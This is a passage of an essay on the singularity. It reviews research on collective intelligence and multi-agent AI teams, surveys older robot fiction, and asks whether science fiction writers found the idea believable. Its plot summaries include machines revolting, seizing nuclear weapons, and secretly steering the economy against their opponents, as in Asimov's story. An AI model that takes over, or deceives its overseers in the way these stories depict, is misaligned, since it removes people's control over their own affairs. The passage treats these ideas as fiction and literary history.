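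This was a reasonable prediction in 2011, but it now looks much weaker. Chess programs improved until a human partner added little or nothing, and computers now write stories and essays, which the post had assigned to humans. Chess is a narrow game, and people may still contribute something in messier work, but the human contribution has to last for this to be a singularity of people and machines, and in chess it didn't. Vinge also doubted the comforting part of the idea, writing in his 2010 notes that a sudden boost to human intellect wouldn't be especially safe, because we are "naturally bloody-minded".

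### Does a group have an intelligence of its own?

Robin Hanson had complained, in the debate that prompted the *Discover* post, that "intelligence" is about as vague a word as "betterness". Psychologists have nevertheless tried to measure it in groups. The evidence for general intelligence in individuals is that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A statistical method called factor analysis finds a single underlying score that accounts for as much of this common variation as possible. This score typically accounts for 30–50% of the variation in people's test results.

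*Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) applied the method to groups, with 699 people in two studies. In the first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, making moral judgements and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.28, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A single factor, called c, explained 43% of the variation, while the next factor explained only 18%.

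Each group then played checkers against a computer. A group's c score correlated with its result at 0.52. The correlations for its members' average intelligence (0.18) and its cleverest member's intelligence (0.13) were not statistically significant. The results were similar in the second study, in which 152 groups of two to five people worked on an architectural design problem. Individual intelligence predicted how well 63 people did on that problem when working alone (0.33), but members' average intelligence did not significantly predict how well groups did (0.18).

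The way members dealt with one another mattered more. Groups had higher c scores if their members were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26), and lower scores if a few people did most of the talking (−0.41). Groups with more women also scored higher, largely because the women did better on the eyes test. This is encouraging for the network route, because technology can change how people interact much more easily than it can change their brains. Woolley and colleagues wondered whether better electronic tools could raise a group's c. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* found c even in groups that communicated only by text, where it explained 41% of the variation, compared with 49% face to face.

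Other researchers have found much less evidence for a general factor in group intelligence. Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, re-analysed six samples and concluded that the data didn't support a general factor that explains much across a wide range of tasks. Bates and Gupta (2016), in *Smart groups of smart people*, traced group intelligence to the intelligence of the members. Members' average IQ accounted for around 80% of the differences between groups in their studies, but they estimated that it accounted for just 3% in the original work.

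*Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (Woolley, Kim and Malone, 2018) is a reply to Credé and Howardson. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), the largest study on the same side, combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for c. How a group collaborated predicted c best, followed by individual skill.

That is a lot of data, but it all came from the same research programme. In *g versus c*, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) reviewed the whole literature up to 2019 and found that every attempt by Woolley or her co-authors to reproduce the factor had succeeded, while every independent attempt had failed at least in part. In one independent study of 86 online groups, only half the correlations between tasks were positive. Across eight samples, Rowe and colleagues found that c correlated with later group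 performance at 0.26, half the figure from the first checkers study. Members' average IQ correlated with performance at just 0.06, but that estimate came from only five samples, and earlier meta-analyses had put the correlation at 0.28.

Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, tested 29 groups of students and found that two factors fitted the results better than one. They also described a review in which the single factor held up for well-structured tasks such as logic puzzles but split into several for tasks that involved planning, creativity or conflicting motives. This is a problem for the network route, because a superintelligence would need to be good at both kinds of task.

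So c may be real, but it is probably weaker and less general than it first looked. The original result compares groups with other groups, so even at face value it doesn't establish that a group outthinks its best member or that a bigger group outthinks a smaller one. The groups also had at most five people, far fewer than the several billion on the planet.

### When several AI agents beat one

It is easier to isolate what connection adds with AI, because researchers can keep everything else the same. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent, meaning a language model that plans, uses tools and reacts to the results, with four kinds of team. In the first, the agents worked separately and the system pooled their outputs. In the second, a coordinator directed them. In the third, they talked to one another as equals, and the fourth combined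 the second and third. The study tested 260 combinations of team, model and task, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave every combination the same tools, prompts and computing budget.

| Type of task | Team | Change relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | with a coordinator | +80.8% |
| Web browsing | equals | +9.2% |
| Planning in a game | all four kinds | −39% to −70% |

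The percentages are relative to a single agent's score. If that score were 30 out of 100, the best financial team would score about 54 and the worst planning team 9. The difference comes mostly from whether the job can be divided. Several agents can study different parts of a company's accounts at once and then combine their findings. In a plan, each step depends on the ones before it, so an agent has to know what the others have done, and it learns this only through messages that leave things out. The agents also share a fixed amount of computation, so sending more messages leaves less for thinking.

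Adding agents also tended to worsen performance on tasks where a single agent already scored above 45%. If this holds generally, the more capable a network's members are, the less they gain from being in it. The best reply is that a superintelligence would work on problems that no single member can solve, where low solo scores leave plenty of room for improvement. That seems right to me, but some of those problems will be more like planning than like accounts.

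The equal budgets also make the test a little unfair to the network route, because each new agent only took a share of the existing budget, while a new member of a real network brings an extra brain or computer. The results therefore show the effect of connection alone, which helped a lot on some tasks and did serious damage on others. The researchers' statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in performance, though it correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations they had held back to test it.

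### A society instead of a single mind

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, make the most confident recent case that the superior intelligence will be a network of people and machines. They call the idea of a single titanic mind improving itself "almost certainly wrong". In their view, every earlier leap in intelligence was social. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, language let knowledge build up across generations, and writing and law let institutions do things that no member understood. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand what the system he worked in did for the economy, and they describe that system as functionally more intelligent than he was. They expect the next leap to come from eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents that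 can copy themselves, divide up a problem and recombine the results.

They also argue from experiments. In an earlier study of two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, members of the same team found that the models work through hard problems by simulating a debate between different perspectives, though nobody had trained them to do this. Training that rewarded only correct answers made the debates more common, and accuracy improved when the researchers amplified the conversation.

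The finding is equally consistent with a single enormous mind, because the whole debate takes place inside one model. Kim and colleagues would count such a system as a single agent, since all the reasoning happens in one place. If a machine can debate a problem internally, it has less need of a network of people and other machines.

The history is also more mixed than they suggest. The primate research they cite links larger groups to larger brains, so individual brains improved along with social life. Chimpanzees live in groups too, and connecting a million of them wouldn't produce a legal code. A fair reply is that human brains have changed little since the invention of writing, while people have become able to do far more together. No individual could design and build an airliner from scratch. That makes it very plausible that organization can multiply intelligence, if the members are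 intelligent enough to begin with.

### What extra links cost

The connections between pairs of people that make a network look promising also take time to maintain. Suppose everyone in an organization works 40 hours a week and spends 24 minutes of that keeping up with each colleague. One person alone gets 40 hours of work done, and fifty people together get 1,020 hours done. A hundred people together get only 40 hours done, the same as one person, because each of them spends nearly the whole week keeping up with the others.

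Fred Brooks described a version of this in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*, in which he argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) looks for the same effect in teams of AI agents that build web applications. The amount of text each agent had to process fell as the team grew to about eight agents, then rose again. A team of eight is far smaller than a network of trillions, though the best number will surely vary with the task, and the amount of text processed doesn't measure the quality of the work.

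Members of a network don't all have to talk to each other. Companies use departments and markets use prices to reduce how much people need to communicate, and Evans and colleagues accordingly want people to put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents. In the example above, if each person keeps up with only ten colleagues, everyone contributes 36 hours however large the organization gets. But output then grows only in proportion to the number of members, not the number of pairs.

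A large group can also be wrong because its members make the same mistakes. If each voter has a 70% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right about 78% of the time and a majority of 101 more than 99.99% of the time. But if they all rely on the same faulty source for one question in five, and all get that question wrong, no majority, however large, is right more than 80% of the time. This matters particularly for AI because a million copies of one model have all learned from the same data and will tend to make the same mistakes.

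Members can also pass mistakes along. Kim and colleagues estimated that teams of separate agents amplified errors 17.2 times, while teams with a coordinator to check the work amplified them 4.4 times. The best defence of the network route is that a network of people and different kinds of machine is more varied than a set of identical copies, and can test its answers against the world. That defence holds only as long as the members stay different, and people who all consult the same few AI systems may not.

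### Solving problems and having aims

A network can solve a problem without wanting to, as a market does when it combines what thousands of farmers and bakers know into a price for wheat. Similarly, in experiments on the wisdom of crowds, someone other than the guessers chooses the question. Centola (2022) points out in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence* that these experiments are based on the assumptions that a correct answer exists and that someone can find it by combining people's guesses, usually without the guessers knowing how their guesses will count.

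One objection to calling a network a superior intelligence is that such an intelligence, at least as Vinge imagined it, would choose its own questions. Corporations are the best counterexample, because they show that something can behave as if it had aims without being a single conscious mind. A company can pursue profit for a century while all its employees leave or die, and Evans and colleagues note that corporations and states act in ways no individual member can fully control.

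A defender can also argue that the network needs no aims of its own. If thousands of firms each want better tools, and each improvement helps them make the next, the network improves even if nothing aims to improve it as a whole. This answer is stronger, but it changes the prediction from superintelligence to what Bostrom calls verticality, which is only very fast progress.

People could supply the aims instead. In his 2010 notes Vinge paraphrased an idea of David Brin's, in which computers act as an extra layer of the brain and the organic part provides the desires and goals. This is easy to picture for one person with one computer, but several billion people want incompatible things, and combining their guesses doesn't help because there is no correct answer to find. Evans and colleagues would handle the conflict as constitutions do, with courts, markets and AI systems that audit other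 AI systems, so that no concentration of intelligence regulates itself. These safeguards are sensible, but they are meant to stop any one part of the network from imposing its aims on the rest, so the better they work, the less the network will behave like a single superior intelligence.

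## Which parts of the singularity were already in older robot and computer stories?

Critics of the singularity say that storytellers got there first, whether the superior intelligence is one machine or a network. The charge is easier to test in pieces. The idea has roughly seven parts:

1. People build an artificial servant.
2. Machines surpass humans.
3. The machines revolt against people or replace them.
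4. Machines design better machines.
5. A network wakes up.
6. Change gets faster and faster.
7. The future becomes one that humans can't understand.

If an older story contains one of these parts, Good and Vinge weren't the first to think of it. They may still have thought of it on their own, because two people who ask what a very clever machine would do can reach the same answer.

### Butler and the inferior race

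In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter published in the Christchurch newspaper The Press in June 1863 under the name "Cellarius", Samuel Butler argued that humans were building their own successors as masters of the Earth. He treated machines as a new kingdom of life, after minerals, plants and animals, in which usefulness to people takes the place of natural selection. Machines were improving quickly while animals barely changed, so "in the course of ages" people would become the inferior race and live as the machines' domestic animals. He thought the machines would treat us kindly because they would need us to build, feed and repair them.

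Butler was unsure whether machines would ever reproduce without us. He wrote that humans would always do this work, but a few lines later that machines might eventually develop the organs for it, since people had every reason to help. Machines were already making other machines in 1863, but Butler left the design of better ones to human engineers.

The letter ends with a call to destroy every machine immediately. Butler argued that if this was impossible, our servitude had already begun. Vinge also thought nobody could stop the process, though his reason was competition between countries and firms.

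In a preface to *Erewhon* written some thirty years after the letter, Butler said that the letter was the first part of the novel he wrote. *The Book of the Machines*, a treatise inside the novel by a scholar of the imaginary country Erewhon, goes a good deal further. The scholar argues that nobody looking at the Earth when it was a hot ball of rock would have guessed that consciousness could come out of it, yet it did. Another kind of mind may therefore follow, as different from ours as an animal's is from a vegetable's, and human experience would not help us imagine it. *Erewhon* appeared in 1872, so Butler described an unknowable successor 111 years before Vinge's column in *Omni*, and he supported the idea with the same sort of analogy.

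The scholar extrapolates too. He supposes that conscious beings have existed for twenty million years, and points out that machines have made enormous advances in just the last thousand. He asks what machines will become if the world lasts another twenty million years. He fears how quickly they are changing, rather than any existing machine, and he would never put much trust in a machine's moral sense. In the novel, he persuades the Erewhonians to destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years.

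The treatise is satire, so it would be unfair to treat it as a serious forecast. It credits a potato with low cunning, and Butler's narrator gives up translating part of it because he can't follow the argument. Butler also mostly compared the speed of machines with that of animals, and hardly argued that the machines' own progress was getting faster. But he described machine supremacy and a mind humans couldn't understand before anyone had built an electronic computer.

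### Servants, slaves and rebels

In *Life, but not as we know it*, a study of popular images of AI, Goode (2018) calls Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* the first science fiction story about a machine uprising. In the play, a factory makes workers out of artificial living matter, and its manager expects them to make goods so cheap that poverty will end. The robots have great strength and excellent memories but no feelings, at least in the early models. Eventually they kill every human except one builder, then discover that they can't make any more robots because the manager's wife has burned the only copy of the recipe.

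The play has robot servants who revolt and replace humans, but nothing like an intelligence explosion. The victorious robots can't copy themselves, let alone design better robots.

The word "robot" comes from *robota*, which means forced labour, and Goode notes that people often read such tales as modern versions of old parables about slave rebellion. He connects *R.U.R.* and Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* (1927) with the industrial conflicts of their day. An essay in The Conversation also reads Čapek's robot as a political figure, one that let him write about an obsession with production and a celebration of progress that had often ended on the battlefield. On these readings, the robots mainly stand for people, and the play isn't a forecast of what machines will do.

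Other scholars trace the servant back much further. Aristotle remarked in the *Politics* that if shuttles could weave by themselves, masters would not need slaves. Kevin LaGrandeur's *Androids and Intelligent Networks in Early Modern Literature and Culture* (2013) follows the idea of the artificial slave through tales of golems, talking brass heads and conjured servants, in which the danger to the maker is that the servant is more powerful than he is. Gregory Hampton's *Imagining Slaves and Robots in Literature, Film, and Popular Culture* (2015) compares how Americans imagine robots with how they once represented enslaved people.

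The same vocabulary appears in the forecasts. Good's ultraintelligent machine had to be "docile". Vinge called the dream behind Isaac Asimov's safety rules for fictional robots wonderful, and described it as having a "willing slave" with a thousand times your abilities.

Slavery helps explain why fictional machines revolt so often. Audiences already know that intelligent beings may rebel when they are forced to work, and a resentful servant makes a good villain. Revolt is the most familiar part of the robot story, but it's also the part that the singularity could most easily do without. As Goode explains, Bostrom worries about a machine that harms us through indifference rather than resentment. In his example, somebody tells a superintelligence to collect as many paperclips as possible without setting proper limits, and it turns the world into a paperclip factory.

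In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), everyone lives alone in an underground room, where the Machine supplies food, air, music and a screen for talking to friends. The main character, Vashti, knows several thousand people but rarely meets any of them in person. People come to worship the Machine, and no one understands all of it any longer. When the apparatus that does the repairs begins to fail, nobody can fix it, and the population dies. Forster's people are about as well connected as Vinge could have wanted, but the connection has made them less capable.

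John W. Campbell, an American writer who later edited the magazine *Astounding*, used a similar idea in "The Machine", which appeared in February 1935 under his pen name, Don A. Stuart (Tell Tale Books, *The Machine*). As mporcius (2021) summarizes the plot, the inhabitants of a distant planet build the Machine and order it to improve their lives. It does everything for them, and after many generations they are ignorant and worship it as a god. It leaves so that they will have to manage for themselves. In the 1950s it comes to Earth, where the same thing happens, and early in the twenty-second century it announces that it is leaving for the same reason. Most people collapse into savagery, but a small group with old-fashioned skills founds a farming community. A few generations later, their descendants move somewhere warmer, stop working and start to worship the memory of the Machine.

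The science fiction editor Lester del Rey, whom mporcius cites, thought the idea that easy living could be harmful was surprising when Campbell's story appeared. If so, readers had forgotten Forster's story, which was then about 25 years old.

### Machines that design better machines

*The Last Evolution* (Campbell, 1932) has the best claim of any older story to be called a singularity story. It is set in 2538, when machines think for themselves and do all the work. The human population has fallen from nearly ten billion to two million. Most people spend their time on games and sports, but a few still do science alongside the machines.

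Then alien ships arrive with a ray that kills everything alive and leaves machines unharmed. The machines beat the first hundred ships and learn that about ten thousand more are coming. What they do next is very close to Good's argument:

1. Nearly all the machines work together on a new brain, F-1, and fill it with six centuries of human research and a century of joint research. This takes them a day.
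2. F-1 follows up a human scientist's hunch about the hydrogen atom and builds a smaller and better machine, F-2, which runs on a far greater source of energy. F-1 wrecks itself in the process.
3. F-2 judges that F-1 isn't worth repairing because "my type is better". It breaks F-1 down and starts building others of its own kind.
4. After the aliens have killed everyone on Earth except two scientists, F-2 builds a power plant nearly five hundred feet high and uses it to make a mind out of pure force.

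The first of these minds attacks F-2, which has to destroy it. The second is a golden sphere that grows as they watch. It finds the alien fleet, turns the flagship inside out without damaging it, tells the aliens that its intelligence is beyond their comprehension, and sends them home. Going by the sunrises in the story, the sequence from F-1 to the sphere takes about three days.

Campbell also explained the speed. One of the scientists, Roal, says that people need thousands of years to change themselves, whereas a machine can do it overnight. Vinge drew much the same contrast sixty years later in his argument from evolution.

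The blog Variety SF noticed the likeness in 2009, when it titled its review *John W Campbell, Jr's "The Last Evolution" (short story, singularity, free)*.

There are differences, though. Campbell's machines improve themselves because they are losing a war, and they don't try to overthrow anyone. The only creature that turns on its maker is a machine that attacks the machine that made it. F-1 also needs Roal's hunch, since Campbell's machines reason perfectly but can't guess beyond the evidence as people can. The improvement also stops eventually. F-2, the narrator, is still around 125,000 years later and describes the force minds as eternal and omniscient. Good's argument has no such final step, though he didn't show that there couldn't be one.

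In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), machines improve more slowly, and people are involved throughout. Four giant computers, called the Machines, run the world's economy. Mathematicians had spent years designing an electronic brain to help with their calculations, then used it to design a more complicated one, and repeated the process about ten times. Nobody can check the results any more. When small errors appear in the economy, the robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the Machines are making them on purpose. They want to push aside people who oppose them, because they have concluded that humanity would be worse off without the Machines. Calvin accepts that the Machines now decide humanity's future and that people can't know what it will be.

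Asimov's takeover is fairly gentle, but it includes machines that help design better machines and a future beyond human understanding, fifteen years before Good's paper. His version is also closer to how an engineer might expect this process to start, because it doesn't require a machine to do the whole job by itself.

### The network wakes

The idea of a network waking up is also an old story, even though this route to the singularity doesn't need a robot or any single machine.

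Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe" (1946) describes a network much like the Internet. Every home has a "logic", a machine with a screen and keys that connects to central stores of information. One of them, Joe, comes off the production line with a tiny variation and tries to be as helpful as possible. It combines facts from all over the network and lets every logic answer any question, including how to commit a murder without being caught. The authorities can't switch the system off because the economy depends on it, but a repairman finds Joe and unplugs it. The intelligence in the story belongs to a single terminal that draws on the network, rather than to the network as a whole.

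In Fredric Brown's "Answer" (1954), engineers link the computers of 96 billion inhabited planets into one machine. Someone asks it whether there is a God, and it replies that there is one now. A man jumps for the switch, but a bolt of lightning kills him and fuses the switch shut.

Arthur C. Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein", published in *Playboy* in the mid-1960s, gave more of a mechanism. Satellites have joined the world's telephone exchanges into one system, and soon afterwards every telephone rings at once. Over lunch, one of a group of engineers points out that the exchanges now contain more switches than a brain has nerve cells, and suggests that the system has crossed a threshold and come to life. Traffic signals, bank records and missiles start to go wrong, and by the time the engineers think of turning off the satellites, it is too late.

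Clarke's engineers infer a mind from the number of connections in a telephone network, and Vinge's argument about the Internet makes much the same weak inference. A telephone network with a hundred billion switches only routes calls unless something has organized those switches to do what a brain does.

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the Americans hand control of their nuclear weapons to a computer, which discovers that the Soviet Union has built one too. The two computers make contact, merge, and use the missiles to take over the world. Vinge had written a version of this story himself in his novella *True Names* (1981). Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* describes its villain as a security program that a government agency cancelled but failed to delete completely. The leftover code grew for years, partly because the networks it ran on kept getting more powerful.

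These networks wake up as alien minds, whereas in Vinge's preferred version the superior being includes the people who use the network. That version appears in older fiction too. At the end of Olaf Stapledon's *Last and First Men* (1930), a species distantly descended from ours can join its members' minds by telepathy into a single mind that understands more than any of them does alone. The result is very similar to Vinge's, although he would have used computers to connect the minds.

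### The features side by side

In the table, "partly" means a work has a weaker or incomplete form of the feature. The last two rows show the forecasts themselves. The row for "The Machine" is based on mporcius's synopsis, which leaves open whether any machine in the story designs another.

| Work | Servant | Surpasses humans | Revolts or replaces | Designs better machines | Network wakes | Accelerating change | Beyond understanding |
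|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Darwin Among the Machines" (1863) | yes | yes | yes | partly | no | partly | no |
| *Erewhon* (1872) | yes | yes | partly | partly | no | partly | yes |
| "The Machine Stops" (1909) | yes | no | no | no | no | no | partly |
| *R.U.R.* (1920) | yes | partly | yes | no | no | no | no |
| "The Last Evolution" (1932) | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| "The Machine" (1935) | yes | yes | no | ? | no | no | no |
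| "A Logic Named Joe" (1946) | yes | partly | no | no | partly | no | no |
| "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) | yes | yes | yes | partly | no | no | yes |
| "Answer" (1954) | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| "Dial F for Frankenstein" (mid-1960s) | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| *Colossus* (1966) | yes | yes | yes | partly | partly | no | partly |
| Good's paper (1965) | yes | yes | partly | yes | no | yes | no |
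| Vinge's paper (1993) | yes | yes | partly | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Some of these entries are debatable. *Erewhon* gets "partly" for replacement because its people destroy the machines first. "The Last Evolution" gets a "yes" because machines inherit the Earth, even though aliens kill the humans. *Colossus* gets "partly" for design because in the 1970 film the computer draws up plans for a much larger successor.

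The number of "yes" cells also doesn't measure how common these ideas were, because the works were chosen for their resemblance to the singularity. Eleven science fiction stories picked at random would match far less well. But one story is enough to show that an idea was available, and each of the seven features appears in at least one work from before Good's paper.

Campbell's "The Last Evolution" contains six of the seven parts, all except the network. Critics who say the singularity repeats old stories therefore have a stronger case than they usually make. They tend to cite *Frankenstein* and *R.U.R.*, which lack the intelligence explosion found in Campbell's story.

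Accelerating change is the rarest feature in these stories. Only Campbell clearly includes it, and he describes a burst of inventions over three days, with no trend measured beforehand. The measured curve came mainly from nonfiction, including Henry Adams's coal figures and Ulam's conversation with von Neumann. Later fiction conveyed the feeling of acceleration. SF Encyclopedia mentions John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975) as an early treatment of information technology speeding out of control.

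### What critics make of the likeness

Erik Sofge's 2014 essay in Popular Science is part of a series on myths about robots that science fiction created or spread. The other myths were that robots are strong and that they are evil. This essay covers the myth that robots are smart and always about to become smarter than us. Sofge thinks that believing in the singularity requires believing this myth.

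Sofge's best observation is that science fiction writers tend not to show how the machine becomes intelligent. In *True Names* it happens years before the story begins, and Vinge explains it in a few paragraphs at the end. In *Colossus* nobody hears what the two computers say to each other. In *The Terminator* (1984) the military system Skynet simply "got smart". Since writers never have to show how it happened, audiences get used to the idea that machines simply become intelligent once computers are powerful enough. Sofge argues that people who predict the singularity make the same jump, from faster processors to minds, and calls this faith.

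Campbell is a partial exception. He describes the creation of F-1 and its successors at length, but mostly in terms of lightning, tentacles and white-hot metal. He tells the reader that the machine produced a better mind, but doesn't explain why it was better.

The criticism is fair to anyone who expects a mind to emerge from processing power alone, but less fair to Good. Much of his paper is about how a machine might handle meaning, using circuits modelled on groups of nerve cells, though his proposals may well have been wrong.

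Sofge also quotes Ramez Naam, a science fiction writer and technologist, who said that AI researchers were only building better specialized systems and weren't heading towards general AI. His evidence was that Watson, the IBM computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, couldn't play chess or drive a car. That description was reasonable in 2014 but no longer is, because a single language model can now write poems, debug programs and solve mathematical problems. Sofge was more careful than Naam, and allowed that machine sentience might be possible.

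The most systematic comparison is by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study how people imagine AI. For *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019) they surveyed 300 works, both fiction and nonfiction, and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Much longer lives | Losing our humanity in the process |
| A life free of work | Becoming obsolete |
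| Machines that fulfil our desires | People no longer needing one another |
| Power over others | Machines turning against us |

The older stories fit easily into Cave and Dihal's classification of hopes and fears. Forster describes a life free of work and people who no longer need one another, and Čapek describes obsolescence followed by an uprising. The singularity fits too, since its enthusiasts hope for longer lives and its pessimists fear the machines. This is good evidence that the emotions around the forecast are old. It is much weaker evidence about the mechanism, because "machines will design better machines" is neither a hope nor a fear.

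Shared themes in fiction and nonfiction also don't show who influenced whom. The essay in The Conversation accuses today's roboticists of living out fantasies that storytellers had first. But it also says that the optimism of the AI researcher Marvin Minsky partly inspired Clarke's *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which case the idea went from a scientist to a novelist. Good advised Stanley Kubrick on the film.

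The same essay takes its argument too far. It says that people have been making human figures for at least 35,000 years, and that an author "uploads" consciousness into an article as a painter does into a picture. If writing an article counts as uploading, almost anything humans do has been done before, and the comparison can't distinguish an old idea from a new one.

Goode is more sympathetic. He traces the story of a creation that turns on its creator back to Prometheus, the Golem and the Garden of Eden, and he calls the singularity a myth for the digital age. He means a story that people keep telling because it gives them hopes, fears and a sense of direction. He says that being a myth doesn't by itself make the singularity false, though it may also be false.

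Goode is most critical of believers, both optimists and pessimists, for insisting that the singularity is inevitable. The physicist Michio Kaku, for example, told a television audience that most experts agree it is, when in fact they disagree. Goode also complains that the myth is about what will become of "humans" in general and leaves out which humans will own the machines or be able to afford the upgrades. People could usefully ask the same questions today about the algorithms that already affect them. He would like to keep the story, because it gets the public interested in a difficult subject, and use it to raise those questions.

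### What Good and Vinge added

Good improved on the stories by turning their plot into an argument. Campbell needed an alien invasion to get his machines started, and Asimov needed a team of mathematicians at each step. Good's argument relies only on his definition of an ultraintelligent machine, not on what the machine looks like or how anybody built it.

Vinge added very few new features. The network that wakes up, the machine that improves itself and the mind we can't understand had all been in print for decades. He put them together, treated the network and the single machine as alternative routes to the same event, and gave a range of dates. The dates don't make his prediction true, but they let anyone check it. While Butler wrote of "the course of ages" and Campbell set his story in 2538, Vinge was writing about his readers' lifetimes, and he used a trend in computer hardware to support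 the timing.

Vinge also took unknowability more seriously than the storytellers had. Butler's scholar said that nobody could conceive of the coming mind, then speculated about whether it would use language. Campbell's golden sphere is supposed to be incomprehensible, yet it makes a short, clear speech to the aliens. Vinge saw that this was a kind of cheating, and he had raised the problem with his fellow novelists in his *Omni* column.

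## Did science fiction writers find the singularity believable?

Science fiction writers mostly liked the singularity as a story idea, but many doubted it as a forecast. Vinge, who did believe in it, warned in his *Omni* column that it put the far future out of novelists' reach. He later wrote in his 1993 paper that authors of hard science fiction, which tries to respect known science, increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future".

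The novelist Kim Stanley Robinson has argued that every science fiction story has a history, stated or implied, that connects its events to our own time. If Vinge is right, nobody can work out that history for a story set in 2200, which is a serious problem for the genre. Vinge also raised a more practical problem in a 2012 lecture. Many readers think a singularity is very likely, so a writer who leaves it out will have trouble seeming realistic to them, whether or not it ever happens.

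Readers can believe a story if it is coherent given whatever it asks them to suppose, whereas a forecast needs evidence to be believable. Good novels have used faster-than-light travel for decades without anyone having to show that it's possible. Much of the disagreement among writers about the singularity makes more sense once it's clear whether they are judging it as a story or as a forecast.

### Writing around the wall

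Vinge's own novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) skips over the singularity. A few people have used stasis fields, inside which no time passes, to travel fifty million years into the future. They come out on an Earth with no other humans and no trace of any. Then somebody murders one of the survivors' leaders, and the reader is left wondering both who killed her and where everyone else went.

The suspects suggest ecological collapse, nuclear war or aliens. One character instead extrapolates from the progress of their own era. By 2200, he reasons, people could increase intelligence itself, and about a century later they would have had goals that earlier humans couldn't understand. Nobody in the book can confirm this, because only someone who was there could know what the singularity was.

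This lack of evidence would be a serious weakness in a forecast, but it works well in a mystery. When the novelist Jo Walton reread the book, she found that most of the plot had worn thin, but she still found the journal of Marta, a woman living alone on the far-future Earth, compelling. The journal depends on loneliness, which readers understand without any theory of superintelligence.

In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), Vinge instead changed the laws of physics, dividing the galaxy into zones. In the Slow Zone, which includes Earth, neither true artificial intelligence nor faster-than-light travel can exist. Both are possible further out, in the Beyond, and superintelligences live in the outermost zone, the Transcend. This lets characters like us have adventures near minds they can't understand. In *The Technological Singularity: An Ideological Critique* (2015), Phillip Stephens calls this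 an admission of defeat for a writer of hard science fiction, since Vinge never explains the physics. Stephens has a point, because Vinge had to invent a very strange galaxy to avoid the future he had forecast.

Other writers found simpler ways to avoid describing the incomprehensible. SF Encyclopedia lists several, including these:

- **Leave some people behind.** Ken Liu's "Staying Behind", which he discusses in University of Oxford's *Narrative Futures* (2020), is about people who stay on Earth after most of humanity has chosen to die and live on as uploaded minds. The uploaded regard them as unfortunates who missed the life raft.
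- **Put the event offstage.** In Charles Stross's *Singularity Sky* (2003), the AI singularity and the scattering of humanity through space happen well before the story begins.
- **Stop before it happens.** In David Marusek's *Counting Heads* (2005), readers feel the strain of the approaching change but never reach the takeoff.

A writer can also give readers a familiar character to care about. In *Ada* (1994), Masaki Yamada uses a far-future avatar of the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace. All of these are sensible ways to tell a story, but they keep the superintelligence out of sight, so they can't make the forecast any more likely. "Staying Behind," for example, shows how it might feel to be left out of a singularity, but not whether anyone can upload a mind.

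### *Accelerando*

Stross, a British former programmer, took a more direct approach in *Accelerando* (2005), which follows three generations of one family through the singularity. The book's nine linked stories form three parts, "Slow Takeoff", "Point of Inflexion" and "Singularity", and the change takes most of a century rather than happening on a single day.

The first hero, Manfred Macx, thinks up business ideas and gives them away. A caller claims to be a Soviet AI trying to defect, but turns out to be a group of uploaded spiny lobsters that want to get away from humans. Manfred helps them leave Earth and then argues for their legal rights. When a colleague objects that the lobsters are only software, Manfred replies that people will say the same about him once he has uploaded himself.

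His daughter Amber and her crew later cross interstellar space as uploaded minds in a ship the size of a soda can. Meanwhile, machines do a growing share of the thinking. At the start of the second chapter, the processors that factories make each day together have nearly as much mental capacity as the babies born that day. By the fourth, processors have 10,000 times the computing power of all humanity.

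The real superintelligences are the Vile Offspring, which grow out of the humans' software and companies. They take the Earth and the inner planets apart to build computers, and trade in a system called Economics 2.0 in which no human can compete. The family retreats first to Saturn and then out of the solar system. The crew also discover that such civilizations tend to die out because they run short of matter and bandwidth, so Stross's singularity is very different from a curve that rises forever.

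The book is about people who have been left behind, including some who no longer have bodies. Readers see the Vile Offspring only from a distance, through these people, who quarrel with their ex-wives and worry about their children. Amber's bodiless crew spend the voyage in a simulated 300-year-old Amsterdam pub because they would go into shock without familiar surroundings. Meanwhile, the copy of Amber that stayed at home has a son, who sues the travelling copy for child support.

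In one scene, the crew argue about when the singularity happened. One says four years ago, another says 2016, and a third calls the idea silly. The joke may have a point. A commenter on Orzel's blog recalls Vinge saying at a convention that the singularity depends on the observer. The world quickly becomes unrecognizable to ordinary humans, but minds that speed up along with it may notice only a gentle change.

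Readers disagree even about whether the ending is happy. Stephens describes a technological utopia with no war or poverty, at least for the people who got away. In the last chapter, *Survivor*, Stross (2005) puts them in a diamond cylinder fifty kilometres long, far from the wreckage of Earth. But in a 2026 comment, posted as cstross, he denied that the book is optimistic about technology. He wrote that by the end our species is extinct and survives only as simulations or memories in something that is arguably not alive.

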